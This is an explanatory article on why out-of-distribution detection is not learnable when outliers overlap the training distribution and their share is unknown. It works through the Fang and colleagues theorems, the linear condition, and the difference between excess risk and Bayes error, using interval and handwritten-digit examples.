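# Why out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned when outliers overlap the training distribution

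## What does it mean to learn out-of-distribution detection?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine learning system's training data. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned, however strange the input. A detector adds the answer "none of these", so that a person or another program can take over. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and treats the task as closely related to anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the typical example of software that identifies insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can track environmental change. Without a detector, the software would count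 a species missing from its training set as a familiar one, and the scientists would draw the wrong conclusion.

A digit reader that receives letters is a simple example of the problem. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on digits mixed with characters from Omniglot, a collection of the world's alphabets. A common detector uses the network's confidence. The network outputs ten numbers that add up to 1, one for each digit, and the detector flags an image as an outlier if the largest number is below a threshold. Other methods do better. On a score averaged over the ten digits and the "unknown" class, where 1 is perfect, a plain network reached 0.595 and the best of the five methods compared reached 0.850.

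Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable with any method. A handwritten capital O can look exactly like a zero, and a lower-case l like a one. If the same image can come from either the digits or the letters, no detector can classify it correctly every time.

### Two distributions and their risks

The in-distribution (ID) distribution, D_I, produces the training data, which in this example are handwritten digits. The outlier distribution, D_O, produces the inputs that the detector should flag, none of which appear in training. The outlier share α is the fraction of test inputs that come from D_O, so test inputs follow the mixture (1−α)D_I + αD_O. All outliers have the same extra label, because the digit reader doesn't need to tell one alphabet from another.

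A loss function puts a price on each mistake: zero for the correct label, something positive for any other. The 0-1 loss charges 1 for every error. The ID risk R^in of a detector h is its expected loss on inputs from D_I, and the OOD risk R^out is its expected loss on outliers. The mixed risk weighs the two by the outlier share:

R^α(h) = (1−α) R^in(h) + α R^out(h).

With one ID class and 0-1 loss, R^in is the false-alarm rate and R^out is the miss rate. With several ID classes, R^in also counts ID inputs assigned to the wrong ID class, such as a 3 classified as an 8.

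Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test images are letters and the rest are digits, and that a detector wrongly flags 5% of the digits and misses 30% of the letters. It makes 40 false alarms and 60 misses, so its mixed risk is 0.10. The same detector would have a mixed risk of 0.175 if letters made up half of the images, and about 0.05 if they made up 1%. Fang and colleagues (2021) introduced α as a weight for how much the unknown classes matter. The mixed risk equals the actual expected loss on test inputs only when α equals the share of outliers among them.

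### From PAC learning to a definition

A standard guarantee in learning theory is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The learner chooses a rule from a fixed set, the hypothesis space H, such as all the functions that a network of a given shape can compute as its weights vary. With enough training data, the learner will, with high probability, choose a rule almost as good as the best one in H. The agnostic version doesn't assume that H contains a perfect rule, or even a good one. The guarantee also holds for every data distribution, with the same sample size sufficient for all of them.

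This requirement is realistic for ordinary classification. Training and test data come from the same distribution, so a rule's errors on a large training set are a fair guide to its later errors, provided that the set of candidate rules is not too rich. For an OOD detector, the training set is a fair guide only to false alarms. It contains no outliers, so it provides no evidence about misses.

The first guarantees got round this by giving the learner information about the outliers. Liu and colleagues supplied a second, unlabelled training set that contains outliers, plus an upper bound on α, the fraction of outliers in that set. An anomaly detector scores both sets. The algorithm subtracts the clean set's score distribution from the contaminated set's, weighted according to α, to estimate how the outliers score. It then sets a threshold that catches, say, 95% of them. The required sample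 size grows as 1/α², so the method needs much more data when outliers are rare.

In 2021, Fang and colleagues did without the second set by having their learner generate artificial outliers and train against those. They proved an "almost" agnostic guarantee, which leaves a small shortfall that the designer can set in advance at any level above zero. The guarantee allows the sample size to depend on the distributions, and it assumes that H can separate known from unknown inputs perfectly. They listed whether full agnostic PAC learnability is possible as an open problem. Zhen Fang and Jie Lu, of the University of Technology Sydney, took up that question with a partly new group and presented their answer at NeurIPS 2022 in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues,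 2024), adds results for AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks inputs.

Both papers use the same definition. A "domain" D is an ID distribution and an outlier distribution, mixed at some outlier share, and a "domain space" is a set of domains. OOD detection is learnable in a domain space for a hypothesis space H if there exist an algorithm A and a decreasing sequence ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows, such that for every domain D in the space

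E( R_D(A(S)) − inf R_D(h) ) ≤ ε(n).

Here S is a sample of n labelled inputs from D_I alone, A(S) is the detector that the algorithm returns, and R_D is the mixed risk at the domain's own outlier share. The infimum over h in H is the lowest risk that any rule in H achieves, or the limit that the risks approach if no rule achieves it. The expectation E averages over the random draw of S.

In the definition, the algorithm and the sequence come before the domain, so one sample size has to work for every domain in the space. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call this uniform learnability in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They also study a weaker, non-uniform kind in which the sample size may depend on the domain.

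The definition requires the excess to be small on average, while PAC learning requires it to be small with high probability. These requirements are equivalent when the loss is bounded. If the expected excess is at most 0.001, then by Markov's inequality the probability of an excess of 0.05 or more is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2%. Conversely, if the excess is small with high probability, its average is also small, because the bound on the loss limits how much the rare bad samples can add.

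### Excess risk is not risk

Learning requires the excess risk, which is the gap in risk between the learner's detector and the best detector in H, to shrink to zero. The risk itself may stay high. For example, if D_I and D_O are the same distribution and α is 0.2, no detector can do anything useful. A detector that flags a fraction F of all inputs has a false-alarm rate of F and a miss rate of 1−F, so its mixed risk is 0.8F + 0.2(1−F), which is lowest at F = 0. The best detector therefore flags nothing and misses every outlier, so its risk is 0.2 but its excess risk is zero.

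The definition therefore excludes errors that no learner could avoid. The Bayes error, the lowest risk that any detector could reach even with full knowledge of both distributions and of α, is part of the infimum and cancels in the subtraction. Any further error due to a poor choice of H cancels too. If H contains only one rule, learning is trivially possible, however bad the rule. A proof that detection is not learnable means that H contains a better detector and that no algorithm can be relied on to come close to it, which is a stronger claim than that some inputs are ambiguous. Risk and excess risk coincide only when the domain is realizable, meaning that rules in H attain zero risk or get arbitrarily close to it.

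### The domains a learner must handle

Whether detection is learnable depends on the domain space, because one algorithm must succeed on every domain in the space. If the space holds a single domain, the algorithm can ignore the training data and return a detector that works for that domain. The task becomes harder as the space grows, because more domains are compatible with the same training sample.

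Most of the theory concerns prior-unknown spaces, where "prior" means the outlier share. A domain space is prior-unknown if, whenever it contains a domain, it also contains the same pair of distributions at every outlier share from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This models the usual situation at deployment, since you can't tell from digits alone how many letters will arrive. A learner that succeeds on a prior-unknown space must meet its bound at every share with the same detector. Fang and colleagues show that the bound then also holds at α = 1, where only misses count.

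The smallest prior-unknown space fixes one pair of distributions and lets only α vary. The total space is the largest and contains every domain. Success on it would give a guarantee with no assumptions about the data, as agnostic PAC learning does for ordinary classification. The separate space lies in between and contains every domain whose ID and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, where the support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability. A domain that pairs photographs of animals with pages of text would plausibly belong to the separate space, but one that pairs zeros with capital Os would not.

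Garov and Chaudhuri use "domain" for the pair of distributions alone and give the learner the share α as a known constant. They prove that for realizable domains, detection is learnable with α known exactly when it is learnable with α unknown. For other domains the two settings can differ, and they note that detection with α known can be learnable even where the supports overlap.

### Overlap, exactly

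The impossibility results turn on overlap, which has a technical meaning. Fang and colleagues say that a domain has overlap if there is a σ-finite measure μ such that the mixture of D_I and D_O is absolutely continuous with respect to μ, and such that the set

A = {x : f_I(x) > 0 and f_O(x) > 0}

has positive measure under μ, where f_I and f_O are the densities of D_I and D_O with respect to μ. A measure assigns a size to sets, as length does on a line, and σ-finite means that countably many pieces of finite size cover the whole space. Absolute continuity means that any set of size zero also has probability zero, which is what allows the densities to exist. The mixture must give weight to both distributions, since at α = 0 it carries no information about D_O. A suitable μ always exists: the sum D_I + D_O will do.

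The definition looks as if it depended on the choice of μ. It does not, because it is equivalent to a condition that never mentions μ. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The event that makes the difference largest is the set where f_I exceeds f_O, and on that set the difference equals the integral of f_I − min(f_I, f_O). Outside the set this expression is zero, so one may integrate it over the whole space, and since f_I integrates to 1,

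TV(D_I, D_O) = 1 − ∫ min(f_I, f_O) dμ.

The integral on the right is the overlap mass. Its integrand is non-negative and is positive exactly on A, so the integral is positive exactly when A has positive measure. Overlap therefore means that the overlap mass is above zero, or equivalently, that the total variation distance is below 1.

With one ID class, the overlap mass is the lowest possible sum of a detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate. If the detector flags the set F, this sum is D_I(F) + 1 − D_O(F), which is at least 1 − TV.

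By the definition, overlap is a yes-or-no property, so two distributions overlap even when their overlap mass is very small. For example, two bell curves of standard deviation 1 have an overlap mass of about 0.32 when their centres are 2 apart, 0.0027 when they are 6 apart, and about six in ten million when they are 10 apart.

### Why intersecting supports are not enough

Two distributions can have intersecting supports without overlapping. For example, the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1, 2] have supports that meet at the point 1, but that point has probability zero under both. Disjoint supports do rule out overlap, because the support of D_I is then an event with probability 1 under D_I and 0 under D_O.

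The supports barely touch in that example, but two distributions with zero overlap mass can also have identical supports. Let D_I be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Let D_O be a distribution on the rational numbers in that interval, listed as q₁, q₂, q₃, …, where q_k has probability 2^−k. Every stretch of the interval, however short, contains rationals and so has positive probability under D_O. The support of D_O is therefore the whole interval, as is the support of D_I. But the rationals have probability 1 under D_O and probability 0 under D_I, because a countable set has length zero. The total variation distance is therefore 1 and the overlap mass is 0, and a detector that flags exactly the rationals is correct with probability 1.

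The definition gives the same answer if we take μ to be length plus D_O. Length alone does not work, because D_O puts all of its probability on a set of length zero. When D_O is added, each rational has positive measure but zero probability under D_I, so f_I must be zero there, while f_O is zero almost everywhere else. The set A therefore has measure zero.

This domain belongs neither to the separate space nor to the overlapping domains, so a theorem about either group need not apply to it. Garov and Chaudhuri describe the 2022 result in terms of overlapping supports, which would include the rationals example even though a perfect detector exists for it.

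For digital images the distinction disappears, because only finitely many pictures are possible. An MNIST picture has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels each, which allows about 10^1888 pictures. On a finite set, the support consists of the pictures with positive probability, so two supports intersect exactly when the distributions overlap. A single picture that can arise both as a zero and as a capital O is enough to make them overlap, however rarely it occurs.

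## Why does overlap make detection unlearnable when the share of outliers is unknown?

A handwritten shape can be as typical of a zero as of a capital O. The detector should accept it if most test images are digits and flag it if most are letters. The training set is the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell from it which decision is right. The impossibility results for overlapping distributions rest on this conflict, which arises even when the learner knows both distributions completely and lacks only the outlier share α.

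### Two overlapping intervals

Suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and outliers are uniform on [1−v, 2−v], where v lies between 0 and 1. The intervals overlap from 1−v to 1, where both densities equal 1, so the overlap mass is v. There is one ID class, the loss is 0-1, and H contains every rule that flags the numbers above some threshold.

Outside the shared stretch, each number can come from only one of the two distributions, and any threshold between 1−v and 1 classifies all of those numbers correctly. Inside it, flagging a piece of length s raises the false-alarm rate by s and the mixed risk by (1−α)s, while accepting that piece raises the miss rate by s and the mixed risk by αs. The best detector therefore accepts the whole stretch when α is below one half and flags all of it when α is above one half, which gives a mixed risk of v·min(α, 1−α).

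A detector that flags a fraction p of the shared stretch and makes no other mistakes has a false-alarm rate of pv and a miss rate of (1−p)v. Its mixed risk exceeds the best possible by pv(1−2α) when α is at most one half, and by (1−p)v(2α−1) when α is larger. This excess is greatest at the ends of the range, where it equals pv at α = 0 and approaches (1−p)v as α approaches 1. The worst-case excess is therefore v·max(p, 1−p), which is at least v/2 for any p.

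For v = 0.2, the mixed risks are:

| Outlier share α | Best possible | Accept the shared stretch (p = 0) | Flag half of it (p = ½) | Flag all of it (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 0.20 | 0.10 | close to 0 |

Every detector does much worse than the best one for some share of outliers. Flagging half of the overlapping region keeps that gap to at most 0.10, and no other choice has a smaller worst case.

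More training data does not help. The largest of n ID numbers is on average 1/(n+1) below 1, so a large sample locates the edge of the ID interval precisely. But the sample has the same distribution at every α, so the learner cannot use it to adjust p to the share of outliers. If p varies from one sample to the next, the formulas hold with the average of p in place of p, and the expected excess at the worst share is still at least 0.10.

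### The linear condition

In this example, the best mixed risk rises linearly from 0 at α = 0 to 0.10 at α = ½, then falls linearly back to 0 at α = 1. The mixed risk of any single detector is a straight line in α, from its ID risk at α = 0 to its OOD risk at α = 1, so no single detector can stay close to the best risk at every α.

Fang and colleagues noticed the same mismatch in an experiment with an energy-based detector, which combines all of a network's outputs into one score and flags inputs that score too low. They trained it on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 samples and plotted its estimated risk against α, alongside the best attainable risk. The detector's risk was a straight line each time. The best attainable risk was also a straight line when the distributions were separate, but it bent when they overlapped. This led them to the central condition of their paper.

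The linear condition requires that for every domain in the space and every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1,

inf R^α(h) = (1−α) inf R^in(h) + α inf R^out(h),

where each infimum runs over the rules h in H. One half of this equation always holds. Every rule has an ID risk of at least inf R^in and an OOD risk of at least inf R^out, so its mixed risk is at least the right-hand side. The curve of best mixed risks therefore never dips below the straight line between its two end values. It may bulge above that line, because the rule with the lowest ID risk and the rule with the lowest OOD risk may be different rules. The linear condition holds when there is no bulge.

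The conference and journal versions number the results differently. The text below uses the journal's numbering, though the journal version misprints "Lemma 1" as "Theorem 1" in some places.

| Result | 2022 conference version | 2024 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of overlap | Definition 4 | Definition 5 |
| Learnability requires the linear condition | Lemma 1 (appendix) | Lemma 3 |
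| Equivalent form of the linear condition | Lemma 2 (appendix) | Lemma 4 |
| One fixed pair of distributions | Theorem 2 | Theorem 2 |
| Overlap breaks the linear condition | Theorem 3 | Lemma 1 |
| Total space | Theorem 4 | Theorem 4 |
| Networks and score-based detectors | Theorem 12 | Theorem 18 |

### Why learning requires it

By Lemma 3, the linear condition holds in any prior-unknown space where detection is learnable. To prove this, suppose that an algorithm A learns detection in such a space, and fix one pair of distributions from the space. Let f(α) be the best mixed risk when the share of outliers is α. Let a_n and b_n be the expected ID and OOD risks, respectively, of the detector that A returns after n training examples.

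The training examples come from D_I alone, so a_n and b_n are the same numbers whatever α is. The expected mixed risk is therefore (1−α)a_n + αb_n, a straight line in α. Since the space is prior-unknown, it contains this pair at every α below 1, and the definition of learnability gives

f(α) ≤ (1−α)a_n + αb_n ≤ f(α) + ε(n).

When α = 0, this becomes inf R^in ≤ a_n ≤ inf R^in + ε(n), so a_n approaches the lowest in-distribution risk as n grows.

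The other end, α = 1, needs an extra step because a prior-unknown space need not contain the pair there. It is enough to show that f(α) approaches inf R^out as α approaches 1. The ID part of the risk is never negative, so f(α) is at least α·inf R^out. For any δ > 0, some rule has an OOD risk within δ of inf R^out. Since f(α) is the lowest mixed risk, it is at most this rule's mixed risk, which approaches the rule's OOD risk as α approaches 1. The limit of f(α) therefore lies between inf R^out and inf R^out + δ for every δ > 0, so it equals inf R^out. Letting α approach 1 in the displayed inequality then shows that b_n lies within ε(n) of the lowest OOD risk.

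For any fixed α below 1, the middle of the inequality approaches (1−α) inf R^in + α inf R^out as n grows. It also approaches f(α), because ε(n) goes to zero. The two limits must be equal, which is the linear condition. Lemma 3 also covers domains that mix several outlier distributions, where the same reasoning shows that the best risk must be linear in all of their shares together.

The conclusion holds under a weaker assumption than the definition of learnability. Suppose the excess risk goes to zero at each α, but at a different rate for each. The straight lines still converge to f(α) at every α below 1, and a limit of straight lines is a straight line, so f would still have to be straight there. Detection therefore remains unlearnable without access to α even if the sample size can depend on the domain, as in the non-uniform learnability that Garov and Chaudhuri study.

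The proof also yields a lower bound on the error. Suppose that at some α the best mixed risk lies a distance G above the straight line between its end values. The learner's expected risk is at least the best mixed risk, so

(1−α)(a_n − inf R^in) + α(b_n − inf R^out) ≥ G.

A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the values it averages, so at least one of the two brackets is at least G. At every sample size, the learner's excess is therefore either at least G at α = 0 or approaches a value of at least G as α approaches 1. In the interval example, the bulge is highest at α = ½, where G = v/2.

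### One fixed pair of distributions

For a single pair of distributions, the linear condition holds exactly when, for every ε > 0, H contains a rule whose ID risk and OOD risk are both within 2ε of their lowest values (Lemma 4).

The proof uses an even mixture, α = ½. If the linear condition holds, the best mixed risk at ½ is the average of the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk. If a rule's mixed risk is within ε of that best value, its excess ID and OOD risks average at most ε. Neither excess is negative, so neither exceeds 2ε. Conversely, suppose that for every ε > 0 some rule is within 2ε of the lowest value for both risks. Its mixed risk is at most 2ε above the straight line at every α, and so is the best mixed risk. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the best mixed risk never rises above the line, and the linear condition holds.

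Theorem 2 concerns the smallest prior-unknown space, which contains one pair of ID and OOD distributions mixed at every outlier share α. Detection is learnable in that space if and only if the linear condition holds. Lemma 3 shows that the condition is necessary. To prove it is sufficient, Fang and colleagues use Lemma 4 to pick, for each n, a rule h_n whose ID and OOD risks are both within 2/n of their lowest values. Their algorithm counts the training examples and returns h_n. Its excess risk is at most 2/n at every α, so the algorithm meets the definition of learnability.

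This algorithm does not use the content of its training data. It is useless in practice because nobody can pick h_n without knowing both distributions, but the definition allows it because the space contains only one pair. The positive half of Theorem 2 therefore means only that H contains a rule that is nearly the best for ID inputs and for outliers at once. It is not evidence that a learner could find such a rule from data.

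The same feature strengthens the negative half of the result. When the linear condition fails for a pair of distributions, even an algorithm built for that pair, with full knowledge of both distributions, falls short at some outlier share. Detection is therefore also unlearnable in every larger prior-unknown space that contains the pair, because an algorithm that succeeded on the larger space would also succeed on the pair.

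### Overlap breaks the condition

Lemma 1 connects overlap with the bulge. Suppose a prior-unknown space contains a domain with overlap, and the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk in H are both 0 for that domain. Then the linear condition fails, and detection is not learnable in the space for H.

The right-hand side of the linear condition is 0 under these assumptions, so we need to show that the best mixed risk is above 0 for every α strictly between 0 and 1. Both densities are positive on the overlap region A but might come arbitrarily close to 0, so we first find a part of A where they are bounded away from 0. For each positive integer m, let A_m be the set of inputs at which f_I and f_O are both at least 1/m. These sets grow with m, and their union is A. Since A has positive measure under μ, some A_m does too, and we fix such an m.

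On A_m, every answer is wrong for one of the two sources. An ID label is wrong if the input is an outlier, and a flag is wrong if it is an ID input. Let ℓ(y, k) be the loss for answering y when the correct label is k, and let K be the number of ID classes, so that K+1 is the label for outliers. The least that any answer can cost, after weighting by the outlier share, is

c_α = min over y of [ (1−α) · min over ID labels k of ℓ(y, k) + α · ℓ(y, K+1) ].

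The second term is positive if y is an ID label, and the first is positive if y is a flag. Since there are finitely many answers, the minimum c_α is also positive. With 0-1 loss, c_α equals min(α, 1−α).

For any rule h, the losses on A_m alone then give

R^α(h) ≥ (c_α / m) · μ(A_m) > 0.

The bound does not depend on h, so the infimum over H is also positive, and the linear condition fails. Replacing 1/m with the smaller of the two densities at each point tightens the bound to c_α times the overlap mass. In the interval example, both densities equal 1 where they overlap, so we can take m = 1. The bound is then v·min(α, 1−α), which equals the best mixed risk.

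With one ID class, the requirement that both lowest risks be 0 is easy to meet. A rule that never flags an input has an ID risk of 0, and a rule that always flags has an OOD risk of 0. Neither rule is useful, but Lemma 1 applies as long as H contains both.

### The total space

The total space contains every domain, including the worst one for the learner. Detection is therefore not learnable in that space for any H containing at least two rules that flag different inputs (Theorem 4).

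If two rules differ in this way, then for some input x, one rule, h₁, assigns x to an ID class and the other, h₂, flags it. Let the ID and outlier distributions both produce x every time, and let its ID label be the one h₁ gives it. Then h₁ has an ID risk of 0 and h₂ has an OOD risk of 0. Since the distributions also overlap at x, Lemma 1 applies, and learning is impossible.

In this domain, the learner receives n copies of the same labelled input and has to decide whether to flag that input in future. The right decision depends only on α, the share of outliers. With 0-1 loss, the best mixed risk is min(α, 1−α), which peaks at ½, so the worst-case excess risk never falls below ½.

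The ID and outlier distributions in this counterexample are identical, which is unrealistic. Theorem 4 rules out a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data, but by itself it does not show that detection fails on any realistic collection of domains. Excluding identical distributions, or allowing only domains with a small overlap mass, would remove the counterexample. Lemma 1 would still apply to the restricted space if a single overlapping domain met its conditions. Removing every overlapping domain does not always make detection learnable either, since Garov and Chaudhuri show that it can be unlearnable, even non-uniformly, with disjoint supports.

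### Neural networks and score-based detectors

Theorem 18 shows that common detectors always satisfy the conditions of Lemma 1 when there is one ID class. It covers two kinds of hypothesis space. The first contains all the rules that a fully connected network of a given shape can compute. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a simple function to the results. The predicted label is the one with the largest output. The second kind contains score-based rules, which compute a single score from the network's outputs and flag the input if the score is below a fixed threshold λ.

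Fang and colleagues consider three widely used scores. The softmax score is the network's confidence, as in the digit reader. The temperature-scaled score is the same confidence computed after dividing all the network's outputs by a constant T. The energy score is T·log Σ exp(f_k/T), where f_k is the network's kth output.

The theorem states that, for both kinds of hypothesis space, detection is not learnable in a prior-unknown space that contains even one overlapping domain. The proof shows that H contains two trivial rules, one that always answers "ID" and one that always answers "outlier". If all the weights of the last layer are zero, the network's output equals that layer's biases for every input, so suitable biases produce either rule. For a score-based detector, the biases must give a score above λ for the first rule and below λ for the second. With the energy score, large positive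 biases produce the first rule and large negative biases the second. Both lowest risks are therefore 0, and Lemma 1 then implies that detection is not learnable.

The argument doesn't depend on the size of the network or the training method. A larger network may represent the best detector for each α more accurately, but training must still produce one detector for all values of α. The result also holds for activation functions other than the rectified linear unit, which the paper uses by default.

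Theorem 18 applies however small the overlap is. In the interval example, detection is unlearnable for both v = 0.2 and v = 0.000001, although in the second case the learner could always keep its excess risk down to about 0.0000005 by flagging half of the shared stretch. "Unlearnable" means that some excess risk remains at every sample size, even if it is too small to matter.

### What changes when the premises do

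Lemma 1 assumes that outliers overlap the training distribution, that their share is unknown, and that the lowest risk is 0 for ID inputs and 0 for outliers. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make detection learnable, but does not always produce a better detector.

One way to make detection learnable is to delete rules from H. In the interval example with v = 0.2, suppose H keeps only the thresholds from 1 upwards, so that no rule may flag the shared stretch. The rule with threshold 1 then has both the lowest ID risk, 0, and the lowest OOD risk, 0.2, so detection is learnable by Theorem 2. But the excess risk vanishes because it is now measured against a worse rule. At α = 0.9, the rule with threshold 1 has a mixed risk of 0.18, while one of the deleted thresholds would achieve 0.02.

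Partial knowledge of α helps. If the learner in the interval example knows that outliers make up at most half of the inputs, it can accept the shared stretch and have no excess risk at any possible share. This bound is enough because the two densities are equal throughout the stretch. In general, with one ID class and 0-1 loss, the best answer at an input x changes from "accept" to "flag" when α passes the threshold f_I(x) / (f_I(x) + f_O(x)). A known range for α therefore determines the best answer at every input except those whose threshold lies inside the range.

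With several ID classes, the lowest ID risk may be above 0 even for a rich H, because the classes can overlap with one another. For example, a handwritten digit that is as likely to be a 4 as a 9 will cause errors whichever label the classifier chooses. When the lowest risk is above 0, Lemma 1 and Theorem 18 don't apply. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some special cases of this kind, even for neural networks. In the conference version, they advise practitioners who cannot avoid overlap between outliers and ID data to consider detection with several ID classes instead of one.

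Whether this helps depends on the loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for misclassifying an ID input, 1 for missing an outlier, and only 0.3 for flagging an ID input. This would suit a system that passes flagged images to a person, where a needless check does less harm than a wrong answer. If a scrawl is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, naming either digit gives an average loss of 0.5, while flagging it gives 0.3. Flagging the scrawl therefore lowers the ID risk, and it is also right if the scrawl is an outlier, so the two cases no longer conflict.

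Four pictures are enough for a complete example: a clear 4, a clear 9, the scrawl and a letter. An ID input is the clear 4 or the clear 9 with probability 0.4 each, and the scrawl with probability 0.2. An outlier is the scrawl or the letter with probability 0.5 each, so the distributions overlap at the scrawl. The rule that names the two clear digits and flags the scrawl and the letter has an ID risk of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is the lowest possible, and an OOD risk of 0. The best mixed risk is therefore 0.06(1−α), which is a straight line in α.

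Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough network can represent any given rule on a finite set of inputs, including this one. By Theorem 2, detection is then learnable for this pair despite the overlap. This confirms the conjecture in its weakest form, for one known pair and an algorithm that need not use its data.

The exception depends on flagging having a low loss. Under 0-1 loss, flagging an ID scrawl incurs a loss of 1 and naming a digit incurs 0.5 on average, so naming a digit minimises the ID risk while flagging minimises the OOD risk. At α = 0.1, naming a digit gives a mixed risk of 0.14 and flagging gives 0.18. The linear condition would require 0.09, which is lower than either option achieves.

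The same conflict arises under any loss that penalizes misclassifying an ID input no more than flagging it. Predicting a label that has a positive chance of being correct incurs no loss when the label is correct and at most the flagging loss when it is wrong, so its expected loss is strictly lower than that of flagging. If H is rich enough to contain the best answer at every input, overlap then breaks the linear condition however many ID classes there are. Adding ID classes therefore removes the conflict only if flagging incurs a smaller loss than misclassifying and the outliers fall where the ID label is already uncertain. With a flagging loss of 0.3, those are inputs whose most likely label has a probability of at most 0.7.

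## Is the impossibility the same thing as Bayes error?

Overlap makes the Bayes error positive, so even a detector that knows both distributions and the outlier share α makes mistakes. The impossibility theorems are about excess risk, not Bayes error. The two are easy to confuse because the same integral appears in both when there is only one ID class.

### The Bayes error of a detector

For example, a form might have a field that should contain a printed zero. ID inputs are always the same zero. Outliers are capital letters, all 26 equally likely, in a typeface whose O and zero are identical. The other 25 letters are easy to flag, but a ring can be either a zero or an O. If a detector accepts the ring, it misses every O, which adds α/26 to its mixed risk; if it flags the ring, it rejects every zero, which adds 1−α. The Bayes error is the smaller of these, min(1−α, α/26).

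The same comparison works at every input. With one ID class and 0-1 loss, accepting x contributes αf_O(x) to the risk and flagging it contributes (1−α)f_I(x). The best detector takes the smaller contribution everywhere, so the Bayes error is

B(α) = ∫ min((1−α)f_I, αf_O) dμ.

This is a standard formula for deciding between two sources. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, rewrites it with the identity min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2, which gives

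B(α) = ½ − ½ ∫ |(1−α)f_I − αf_O| dμ.

At α = ½, the Bayes error is half of the overlap mass (1 − TV). In the form example, the overlap mass is 1/26, so the Bayes error is 1/52.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the same formula to software for telling AI-written essays from human ones. If an essay could have come from either source, no algorithm can classify it correctly every time, however much training data it has. Changing what the classifier observes can help, though. A longer essay may contain more evidence, and the added text cannot make the best possible classifier worse. A typeface with a slash through the zero would eliminate the Bayes error on the form.

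The Bayes error is positive exactly when the distributions overlap and α lies strictly between 0 and 1. At α = 0 or α = 1, one of the two terms in the minimum is zero everywhere, so the Bayes error is zero. At any other α, the minimum is positive exactly where both densities are positive, and overlap means that this region has positive measure. B(α) lies between min(α, 1−α) and max(α, 1−α) times the overlap mass.

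### Why a positive Bayes error does not prevent learning

Ordinary classification can have a positive Bayes error too. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys what a learner can do when some labels are wrong. In the simplest model, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988, each label has the same probability η, below one half, of being flipped. Any input can then appear with either label, so the inputs labelled 0 overlap with those labelled 1.

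Suppose a rule has a true error rate r. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the label is correct and the rule is wrong, or when the label is flipped and the rule is right. Its disagreement rate is therefore

(1−η)r + η(1−r) = η + (1−2η)r.

With η = 0.2, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26%. Noise narrows the differences between rules but does not change their ranking, so a learner can still find a good rule by picking the one that disagrees least with the training labels.

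Diochnos shows that if H is a finite set of |H| rules that includes the true one, and the learner knows an upper bound η_b on the noise rate, then 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1−2η_b)²) examples are enough for a true error below ε with probability at least 1−δ. For 1,000 rules, ε = δ = 0.05 and η_b = 0.2, this comes to about 23,500 examples, 2.8 times as many as with η_b = 0. As the number of examples grows, the learner's risk on noisy labels approaches 0.2 and its excess risk approaches zero.

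The same holds without any assumption about how the noise arises. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, construct a learner whose excess risk is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most a constant times

√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

L* is the lowest risk in H, and d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. The constant is in the hundreds of millions, so the bound is useful for understanding the rate of learning but not for estimating practical sample sizes. A positive L* slows learning but doesn't prevent it. The excess risk shrinks like 1/√n, compared with 1/n when L* is zero, so halving it takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much. No learner can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

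An ordinary classifier can handle overlap because its training set contains both classes, in the same proportions as future inputs. When an input is ambiguous, the labels show which answer is more often right. An OOD detector has no such labels to show whether most future rings will be zeros or Os.

### Two claims about overlap

Overlap supports two separate claims. The first is that risk cannot approach zero. For any outlier share α strictly between 0 and 1, every detector has a risk of at least B(α). This claim doesn't involve learning, since it holds even for a detector that knows everything. The second is that excess risk cannot approach zero for a learner that doesn't know α. For some α, its risk stays above the best attainable risk by a fixed amount, however much ID data it has.

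Fang and colleagues proved the second claim. Garov and Chaudhuri blur the distinction in their introduction by citing the 2022 theorem for the statement that perfect detection "with no risk" is impossible when the supports overlap. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the result more accurately, as ruling out consistency (excess risk going to zero) in the general agnostic setting.

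Neither property implies the other, and all four combinations occur:

| | Excess risk can vanish | Excess risk cannot vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error is zero | One known pair without overlap | All pairs with disjoint supports |
| Bayes error is positive | Classification with noisy labels; one known overlapping pair with α known | One known overlapping pair with α unknown |

The top-right entry comes from Garov and Chaudhuri, and Ben-David and colleagues found a similar result. They study learners that see only positive examples, in a model where a fixed rule determines every label, so the Bayes error is zero. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary classification but not for learning from positive examples alone.

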